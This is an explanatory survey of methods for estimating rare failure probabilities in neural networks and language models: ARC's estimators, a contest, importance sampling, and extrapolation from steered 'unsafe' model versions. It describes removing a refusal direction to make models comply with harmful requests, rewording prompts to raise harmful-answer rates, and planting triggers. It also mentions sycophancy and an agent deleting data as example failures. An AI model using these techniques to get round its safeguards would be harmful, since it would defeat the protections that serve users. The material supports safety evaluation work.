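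Having new weights at every layer also matters. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at each step, so errors can build up in a correlated way even if the weights are random. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder, partly because they can in principle carry out any computation.

### Half-spaces, logical formulas and permanents

ARC has found similar methods for other problems whose answer is the average of a product of many random factors. One such problem, about random half-spaces, is to estimate the probability that a random vector $x$ in $n$ dimensions has a non-negative dot product with all of $k$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$. Each condition holds half the time, so treating the conditions as independent gives $2^{-k}$, but directions that happen to be close together make the true probability higher.

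The method in *Competing with sampling* adds one condition at a time. Let $h_t(x)$ be 1 if condition $t$ holds and 0 otherwise.

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by $h_t$, and replace the result with the polynomial of degree at most $d$ that fits it best.
3. After the last condition, calculate the average of the final polynomial exactly.

The degree $d$ is the largest whole number for which $n^d$ is at most the number of samples the method has to match. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, $d$ is 3.

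An example with two conditions and polynomials of degree 1 shows how this works. For a standard normal $x$ and directions of length 1, the best fit to $h_1$ is $0.5 + 0.399\,(v_1 \cdot x)$. Multiplying by $h_2$ and taking the average gives $0.25 + 0.159\,(v_1 \cdot v_2)$ as the estimated probability that both conditions hold. If the dot product of the two directions is 0.3, the estimate and the exact answer are both 0.298 to three places. Assuming independence would give 0.25, because it leaves out the linear term, which carries the direction of the first condition.

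ARC also applies this approach to random logical formulas like the three-clause example. In these problems we know the distribution of the remaining factors, so we can work out which parts of the polynomial are likely to matter and keep those. ARC lacked this information when it looked for a better loss than KL divergence for trained networks.

Permanents were less of a challenge than they first appeared. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row so that no two share a column. An $n \times n$ matrix has $n!$ such products. If the entries are randomly 1 or $-1$, different products are uncorrelated, and the expected square of their average is $1/n!$. Estimating the average as zero therefore beats sampling until the number of samples approaches $n!$, which is about $2 \times 10^{18}$ for a $20 \times 20$ matrix. For a harder class of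 random matrices, ARC's algorithm still does worse than sampling.

Small changes to these problems can also make them too hard for current methods. ARC has no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution or from a learning algorithm.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge because its own algorithms break down in deep networks. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

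In a contest run by AIcrowd, each entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, with any share below half counted as half. Lower scores are better. An entry that exceeds the budget on a network gets the score it would have received for answering zero. For the final ranking, AIcrowd runs the entries on networks that nobody has seen.

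The networks have changed from round to round, as AIcrowd describes in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The prizes for the two main phases total at least $150,000.

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
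| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

At two operations per weight, each budget pays for about 65,000 runs of the network.

AIcrowd reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, which was not what ARC had hoped for, and that the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. If the conjectured error of $(L/n)^K$ is right, this change reduces the error at $K=3$ by a factor of about 500. But based on Wu and colleagues' operation counts, their factorised algorithm with $K=3$ would need about four times the Phase 2 compute budget, so contestants who want to use third-order cumulants have to find a method that uses less compute.

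*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's unofficial survey, reports that the advantage of ARC's $K=3$ algorithm fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the algorithm was also unstable. One contestant's explanation is that an error in the estimated mean neither grows nor shrinks as it passes through a layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

Some of the best published entries combined sampling with knowledge of the weights. One used a quick Gaussian estimate to find neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, which are easy to calculate, and sampled the uncertain ones. Others used the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so they could account for the input's length exactly and use a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions instead of random ones.

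The survey covers only methods that contestants chose to publish. The top entries on the public leaderboard came with no explanation, and the participant used a language model to help summarise the rest, so the survey's findings are provisional. The contest also scores estimates of average outputs rather than rare events, and sampling is a much stronger competitor on averages.

ARC awards separate prizes for ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. When AIcrowd announced Phase 2, it was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026.

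## Small language models: extrapolation against importance sampling

Before ARC turned to random networks, Wu and Hilton compared four estimators on small language models trained on real text and code. Two of the estimators search for inputs that produce a rare output, and the other two extrapolate from the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. The search methods did better, though a later comparison on the same models, with different scoring, was less favourable to them.

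### The models and the rare events

The three models are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. For each input, a model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature 0, it always outputs the token with the highest logit. The rare event is that one particular target token has the highest logit. The target is harmless (Hilton's example is "tree"), but the event is exactly defined and doesn't require a catastrophe detector.

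Wu and Hilton, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, used eight input distributions.

| Name | Length in tokens | What the inputs look like |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Random hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces, as common as in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, always ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, always starting with "if" |
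| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Pieces of Spanish words |
| icl | 29 | A spelling pattern such as "A for American R for Return", with random words |

Each token is independent of the others, so an input from the english distribution is a string of unrelated words. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the last four only after finalising the methods. The results were qualitatively the same for both sets of distributions.

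To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator could use about $2^{16}$ runs of the model, which is too few for naive sampling to be much use anywhere in this range.

### Two ways of searching for the target

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $G$ that favours the target token, and reweights the hits:

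$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\left[\frac{D(x)}{G(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target $t$ and 0 otherwise. An input that produces $t$ and is a million times more common under $G$ than under $D$ therefore counts as a millionth of a hit. The hard part is finding a good $G$, and both of Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients to do so.

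Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. The gradient of the target's logit gives a rough measure of how much the logit would rise if token $v$ stood at position $i$. ITGIS averages this over many inputs to get a score $s_i(v)$, and changes the token's probability to

$$G_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right).$$

The constant $T$ controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. If a token's score is $2T$, its probability is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before rescaling.

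The scores have to be averages over inputs from $G$, but $G$ depends on the scores. ITGIS gets round this by improving both together:

1. Set every score to zero, so that $G$ is the same as $D$.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from $G$, and calculate an estimate from the weighted hits.
3. Use the gradients from the batch to update the scores, giving less weight to older batches.
4. Repeat with the new $G$, and finally average the estimates from all the batches.

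Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it can miss combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose each of these tokens is equally likely to be any of a hundred, so the true probability is 1/100. If ITGIS puts nearly all its weight on one token in both positions, almost every sample has a matching pair, but each gets a weight of only $1/100 \times 1/100$. The estimate is then about 1/10,000, a hundred times too low, because the other 99 matching pairs hardly ever appear.

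Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can handle such combinations because it scores whole inputs. It uses the target's logit $M_t(x)$ directly:

$$G(x) \propto D(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

MHIS can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The Metropolis–Hastings rule sets the acceptance probability so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input with the frequency $G$ specifies. The early steps depend on the starting point, so MHIS discards them. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal method from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

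The weights also need a normalising constant, which MHIS estimates from the same inputs. When we substitute it into the formula, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{hits}} e^{-M_t(x)/T}}{\sum_{\text{all visited inputs}} e^{-M_t(x)/T}}.$$

Suppose half of the inputs the walk visits produce the target, and the target's logit is $10T$ higher on those inputs than on the others. Each of the other inputs then gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much weight, so the estimated probability is about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$.

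Both methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target, just as naive sampling does.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can give a positive probability estimate even when the target token never has the highest logit in any sample. It works on the 512-dimensional activation vector that the final matrix multiplication converts into logits.

1. Run the model on $n$ inputs from $D$ and record this vector each time.
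2. Whiten the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Choose a direction, and split each whitened vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a part $b$ perpendicular to it.
4. Pair every $a$ with every $b$, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

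The last step treats $a$ and $b$ as independent. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both are extreme, and each is extreme in one run out of a hundred. A thousand runs then contain about ten extreme values of $a$ and ten of $b$, but probably no run with both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives a million combinations, of which about a hundred have both extremes, so QLD estimates the probability at $10^{-4}$. This estimate is correct if $a$ and $b$ are independent.

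With 65,536 runs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations of $a$ and $b$, which would take too long to check one by one. For a fixed $b$, each rival token beats the target whenever $a$ lies on one side of a threshold, so the values of $a$ for which the target wins form a single interval. QLD therefore sorts all the values of $a$ once, then uses a quick search to count how many fall in the interval for each $b$.

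The choice of direction matters because recombining helps most when $a$ and $b$ contribute about equally to the event. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ might require one condition on $a$ and one on $b$, each with probability $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. About two of the 65,536 runs satisfy each condition, so about four of the combinations produce the event. If the event depends on $a$ alone, there are only 65,536 values of $a$ to test, and QLD does no better than naive sampling. After trying several alternatives, Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target.

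Even with an equal split, the synthetic samples give a less precise estimate than real ones. The four hits in this example all come from the same two values of $a$ and two values of $b$, so the relative error is about 110%, compared with 48% for 4.3 billion separate runs.

A more serious problem is that whitening removes correlation but not dependence. Suppose $a$ is extreme only on inputs that end with a bracket, and $b$ only on inputs that end with a letter. No input makes both extreme, but QLD still combines their extreme values and gives a positive probability to an event that cannot happen. If one feature of the input makes both extreme, the estimate is too low.

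According to Hilton, QLD grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. The Gaussian did not fit the tails, and most of the benefit came from splitting the logits in two. Wu reports that more mechanistic estimators based on covariance propagation also performed poorly because the activations of these models are far from Gaussian, especially when the inputs could take only a few values. He also tried using a Gaussian for only one of the two parts, which gives a positive estimate even when no combination comes close to producing the target, but this did worse than plain QLD.

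Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a deliberately simple baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, fits a Gaussian to this gap, and estimates the probability that the gap closes. If the average gap is 12 and its standard deviation is 2, the gap must fall six standard deviations below its average to close, which has a probability of about $10^{-9}$. The estimate is very sensitive to the shape of the distribution. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be 25 times higher.

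### Scoring the estimates

Ordinary squared error would be useless here, since an estimate of zero for a probability of $10^{-9}$ has a squared error of only $10^{-18}$. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability $p$ and the estimate $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

| Size of the error | Loss if the estimate is too high | Loss if the estimate is too low |
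|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Factor of 100 | 3.6 | 94 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 |

The loss penalises a large underestimate far more than an equally large overestimate, which suits a safety test. It is also a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is lowest when the estimate equals the expected value of the true probability. If a token is equally likely to have a probability of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$, the best estimate is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

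A constant estimate gives a baseline for judging these scores. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, the best constant estimate is their average, about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$. It uses no information about individual tokens and has an average loss of about 2.4.

An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss, and some of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate $x$ with

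$$ax^c + b,$$

and chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. To avoid rewarding a fit that merely memorised the answers, they scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. GLD has its own formula with four fitted constants.

After this adjustment, the loss mostly measures how well a method separates rarer tokens from more common ones. The constant $a$ removes any consistent bias, so a method that always overestimates by a factor of 1,000 gets a perfect score. The constant $c$ corrects estimates that are too spread out or too close together on a logarithmic scale. The constant $b$ replaces every zero with a sensible small number. Naive sampling nearly always returns zero, so it becomes the best constant estimate, which Wu and Hilton used to represent it. Separating tokens by rarity is useful, but a developer who wants to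 keep a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ needs an accurate estimate of the probability itself.

### Results with the adjustment

Both importance sampling methods had a lower average loss than QLD, which had a lower loss than GLD. GLD was barely better than the best constant estimate. The order was the same when Wu and Hilton used the squared error of the logarithms instead, so it did not depend on the Itakura–Saito loss's heavier penalty for underestimates.

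ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are harder to approximate with a straight line and respond more to combinations of tokens. This explanation fits the design of the two methods, although three models with at most four layers are weak evidence for a trend.

The results also varied a good deal between distributions. MHIS did particularly well on hex and icl, while ITGIS was far better on spanish. When an audience member asked about the wide spread in QLD's scores, Hilton suggested that some distributions may be much harder than others.

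ARC found it encouraging that QLD needed only an independence assumption about the last layer to beat naive sampling. But naive sampling is easy to beat in this test, which covers probabilities at which it almost always fails. Wu himself calls the baselines that QLD beat "quite weak".

### Results without the adjustment

The adjustment requires the true probabilities of many rare tokens, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore scored the raw estimates, using the same models, distributions and reference probabilities.

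To do this, they needed a loss that stays finite at zero. Theirs can be written as

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^q (t-p)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$, errors in the two directions count almost equally, and a factor of ten costs about 3 either way. An estimate of zero costs roughly as much as an estimate of $\varepsilon$. In their nearly symmetric test, $\varepsilon$ was $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, so answering zero for a token with probability $10^{-9}$ was about as bad as being 300 times too low.

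The raw estimates from ITGIS and MHIS were often zero for the rarest tokens, because the methods found no input that produced them. QLD's raw estimates avoided zeros but were usually too high, and their bias was worst for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a fifth method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Like QLD, it works with whitened activations near the output, but it approaches the rare event in stages:

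1. Fit a probability distribution to the sampled activations, and draw a population of activations from it.
2. Score each one by how far the target's logit is above or below its strongest rival.
3. Discard the lowest-scoring activations, copy the others to replace them, and move the copies around at random without letting them fall below the new threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target wins, then multiply together the shares that survived each stage.

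If a tenth survive each time, nine stages reach a probability of $10^{-9}$. The fitted distribution is a Student-t, which gives extreme values more probability than a Gaussian does. In tuning runs, Gaussian versions had about five times the loss of matching Student-t versions. The method still treats the whitened coordinates as independent, which is the assumption that causes trouble for QLD. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but argue that the assumption is at least explicit in their version and easy to replace.

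The best method depended on the loss:

| Loss | How GA-AMLS compared |
|---|---|
| Squared error of the logarithms | Better than QLD on all three models |
| Nearly symmetric ($\alpha = 1.5$) | Better than all the older methods on the 1-layer and 4-layer models, tied with QLD on the 2-layer model |
| Strongly against underestimates ($\alpha = 2$, and Itakura–Saito) | Worse than QLD |

QLD does well under the last type of loss because its errors are mostly in the direction that the loss penalizes less. GA-AMLS has less overall bias, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced such underestimates on the hex distribution mainly to errors in the tails of the fitted distribution.

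On the 2-layer model with the nearly symmetric loss, QLD was also the strongest of the older methods, so the importance samplers' lead there disappeared when the scoring changed. This doesn't show that Wu and Hilton's ranking was wrong, because they measured how much information the estimates contain after calibration, while Parulekar and Liu measured how good the estimates are without it. The second measure is closer to a developer's situation.

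If a developer calibrated QLD on tokens common enough to count directly and applied the same correction to rarer ones, the correction would probably be too small where it matters most, because QLD's overestimation grows as tokens get rarer. It would also be risky to treat QLD as a cautious estimator. It usually overestimates on these models, but the method doesn't guarantee this, and a hidden common cause of $a$ and $b$ would push the estimate down.

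Some of the measured error comes from the reference probabilities, which are based on only a few hits each for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu put this noise at up to 0.19 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5. The estimators' errors had a spread of 0.6 to 3.1, so noisy references cannot explain the main differences between methods. When Parulekar and Liu removed the noisiest references, they found that the advantage of GA-AMLS was concentrated among the rarer events.

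### What the comparison leaves out

A single output token is an unrealistic example of a catastrophe, because a developer could block any token that was dangerous. ARC worries about failures that involve long outputs or actions in the outside world, such as making and carrying out a plan. Some later work estimates the probabilities of whole outputs instead, including *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*.

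Temperature 0 also removes the randomness with which chatbots usually choose their words. The tokens in real prompts are not independent, either. Wu and Hilton needed independence to define ITGIS, and it made MHIS much easier to implement. QLD and GLD only need samples, so they could run unchanged on realistic prompts, but neither study tested them on such prompts.

Wu and Hilton's test did not use the strongest form of either approach. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC's post about the experiment, mentions more advanced samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, that might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. Wu and Hilton did not implement them because they were more interested in extrapolation. Their extrapolation method QLD, however, ignores almost everything that happens inside the network. When an audience member asked Hilton in what sense it looked inside the model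 at all, he replied that it uses the final hidden layer, and that he hoped later methods would make much more use of the earlier ones. He also conceded that the distinction between methods that look inside the model and black-box methods is somewhat arbitrary, since the supposedly black-box ones rely on gradients.

### Why ARC continued with extrapolation

Hilton accepts that black-box methods are ahead and thinks they could be useful even if they fail in the worst case. ARC continues with extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Extrapolation does not, which is why Wu and Hilton call it "non-constructive". This difference matters if such inputs are infeasible to find, as with a cryptographic hash. It also matters for training, because training a model to reduce an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, while extrapolation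 might offer something new.

The experiment could hardly have tested this advantage. Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities by sampling, so the model had to produce every target token at least a few times across $2^{32}$ random inputs. Inputs that produce these tokens are therefore not astronomically rare, which favours methods that search for them. A fair test of ARC's argument would need a trained model whose failures are practically impossible to find but have a known probability. Somebody would have to build these failures into the model deliberately, for example by planting a trigger whose frequency they can calculate.

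Even then, the estimator would have to find the trigger's structure in the weights, which QLD cannot do. If the trigger never fires in the sampled runs, it may leave no trace in the activations that QLD recombines. Hilton says ARC has not shown that mechanistic estimates match sampling in realistic transformers, because a trained model contains a lot of structure that an algorithm would first have to find.

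## Sampling methods that make failures more frequent

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on single tokens from small models. Other researchers have since applied related methods to the full answers of chat models. Most of these methods make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this, while others measure a risk where it is large and extrapolate to where it is small. A heuristic argument has to beat these methods to be useful in practice.

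### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A chat model normally picks its words at random, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the answer to prompt $x$ is a failure. The overall failure probability is the average over prompts:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[q(x)].$$

Suppose two models both have $p = 10^{-6}$. Model A fails with probability $10^{-6}$ on every prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in a million and never on any other. If a tester samples ten million answers to one ordinary prompt, A will almost certainly fail at least once and B almost certainly won't fail at all. A's failure rate stays the same if the distribution of prompts shifts, but such a shift can make B fail more often, and a user who finds a prompt on which B fails can make it fail every time.

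Wu and Hilton's importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, search for rare inputs, because the models in that experiment always output the top token, so $q(x)$ was either 0 or 1. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare outputs instead. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them, and used an automatic judge to decide which answers were harmful.

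| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the top token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge's error rate is lower than that, at least on refusals.

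### Sampling from an unsafe version

Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers:

1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and subtract the average activations. The difference gives a "refusal direction".
2. Remove part of this direction from the activations while the model writes. This produces an unsafe version that complies more often.
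3. Sample $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the unsafe version, and let the judge $C$ mark each one.
4. Weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model.

If $P$ is the original model and $U$ the unsafe one, the estimate is

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{U(y_i \mid x)}\,C(y_i).$$

The ratio is easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated failure probability is $0.5/5{,}000 = 10^{-4}$.

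Removing more of the refusal direction produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the original model's, and the importance weights vary more. Angell and colleagues therefore also blend the token probabilities of the original and modified models, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use the same settings for all of them.

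They report that this method matches naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, based on comparing 500 or 1,000 weighted samples with 10,000 ordinary ones. But at a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 samples contain only one failure on average, so the reference value is uncertain by about 100%. The comparison also excludes every request for which the reference was zero. A request with a true rate of $10^{-5}$ has a 10% chance of being included, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high. The reported reduction is therefore believable for rates of about $10^{-3}$ and above. At $10^{-4}$, the test can hardly show how accurate either method is, and the true reduction could be more than 20-fold. The sample count also leaves out the computation needed to choose the settings and to run the original model on each sampled answer to calculate its weight.

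Angell and colleagues tried the same approach on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on making up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. On both models they tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarer behaviour.

### Failures that the unsafe version misses

Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* splits the squared relative error of an estimate from $N$ samples into two parts:

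$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is how often the unsafe version fails, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two models distribute their failures. If the unsafe version failed half the time and distributed its failures exactly as the original does, $\chi^2$ would be zero, and a hundred samples would be enough to estimate the original's failure probability to within 10%, however small it is.

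A huge $\chi^2$ can go undetected in the samples. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, with probabilities $10^{-6}$ and $9 \times 10^{-6}$, and the unsafe version gives the first half the time and the second once in a million. A thousand samples from the unsafe version will contain about 500 copies of the first answer, all with the same weight, and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate will then stay near $10^{-6}$ from test to test, though the true probability is $10^{-5}$. In about one test in a thousand, the second answer appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1%.

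This is a reason to distrust Angell and colleagues' smallest estimates. They put the probability that Phi-4 answers one request about belittling people because of their gender at $5 \times 10^{-12}$. No reference value exists to check an estimate that small, and an answer that the steered model rarely gives could easily account for most of the true probability.

Steering also requires examples. Building the refusal direction takes requests that the model refuses, and for sycophancy Angell and colleagues needed sycophantic answers. Iterative Unalignment avoids this need by training the unsafe version's weights to increase a substitute score, such as the probability of a step that the failure requires. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the score could be the probability that the agent writes a delete command. A penalty for departing from the original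 model keeps the weights from changing too much.

Tests of this method on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters covered more than 300 events, with independently checkable probabilities down to $10^{-9}$. For events between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ that depend on the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than naive sampling, counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error on events below $10^{-7}$ stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs, on average. This is a much stronger result than a 20-fold gain in efficiency at $10^{-4}$, but for much simpler failures. The score also has to cover all the important ways of failing, and the penalty cannot recover any that are left out.

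*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more general framework, which uses a random walk through possible answers, guided by a score. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments mainly concern the readability of stories from a small model. In the Iterative Unalignment experiments, such a walk found no examples of the target events that were rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

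Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble, samples many answers from the original model rather than from an unsafe version, and pauses at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful. Suppose it has 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and the model's activations suggest that two of them may turn harmful. The method can replace these two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and keep 50 of the other 98, which share the remaining 0.98. Each copy that ends harmfully then counts for 0.0004 instead of 0.01, so the method can detect rarer events with the same number of answers.

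Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the answers, though a poor grouping makes it less efficient. The samples also remain usable if the developer later changes the definition of failure, whereas an unsafe version built for one definition may miss failures under another. But if half-written answers contain no sign of the coming failure, the method has no basis for choosing which ones to copy and does little better than naive sampling.

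### Extrapolating from a mixture of two models

Logit Path Extrapolation, introduced in May 2026, also uses an unsafe version but does not reweight its answers. At each token, it mixes the logits of the two models:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\,z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the unsafe one. The method starts near the original and lowers $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half are harmful. It then moves back towards the original, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stops when none are harmful. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extends it to $\alpha = 1$. If the rate is 10% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, the line gives $10^{-5}$ for the original model.

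The straight line is an experimental result, but a simple case shows why it might appear. If a single token decides between complying and refusing, the log odds of complying are exactly linear in $\alpha$, and for rare events the log odds nearly equal the log probability. A long answer depends on many such choices, so a straight line is less certain.

The developers tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B and a version of it without the refusal direction. From 200 harmful requests, they kept those that the model never complied with in 100 attempts. They checked whether Logit Path Extrapolation and naive sampling could each identify the requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit Path Extrapolation performed as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

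This saving applies to sorting requests, not to estimating their failure rates, because a method whose estimates were all a thousand times too low would get the same score. The new method also beat importance sampling, but the developers drew the importance samples straight from the unsafe model, without the blending, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The test therefore does not show that extrapolation is better than importance sampling at its best.

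A commenter raised the problem that the unsafe model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model calls the user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the unsafe model often says "numbskull" and almost never says "buffoon". Nearly all the insults from the mixtures will be "numbskull", so extrapolating the line gives an estimate of $10^{-6}$, when the true rate of insults is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. This error is dangerous because it makes the original model look safer than it is. If there is one way to refuse and several ways to fail, the log odds of failure curve upwards as $\alpha$ rises, so a straight line through the earlier points gives an estimate that is too low.

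The commenter suggested limiting how much more likely the mixture can make any token than the original model does. If the limits along an answer multiply to at most 1,000, no failure can become more than 1,000 times as common. If the mixture then fails 10% of the time, the original must fail at least once in 10,000 answers on average. Extrapolation gives no such guarantee, but this bound can only show that a model is dangerous, not that it is safe. The bound also weakens quickly as answers get longer, since a factor of 2 at each of 100 tokens multiplies to about $10^{30}$.

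### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

These methods estimate $q(x)$ for one prompt at a time, and a small change to the prompt can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. One rewording of the request about gender raised Phi-4's estimated failure probability from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. The high estimates are easier to trust than the low ones because direct sampling can check them. In a test on 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each version, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

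A developer therefore needs to know how high $q(x)$ may go among prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict this. They measure $q(x)$ for a few hundred prompts, transform it to

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln q),$$

and fit a straight line between $\psi$ and the logarithm of the share of prompts with a higher value. The fit uses only the ten riskiest prompts.

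Suppose the line puts the riskiest prompt in a hundred at $q = 10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in a thousand at $10^{-4}$. Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has then multiplied the exponent by 2/3. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have an exponent of about $-2.7$, or $q = 0.002$, and the riskiest in 100,000 an exponent of about $-1.8$, or $q = 0.017$. The method can give these estimates even if none of the thousand tested prompts produced a harmful answer.

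Jones and colleagues measured such small values mostly by calculating the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which takes a single run of the model. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts for two Claude models and their base versions.

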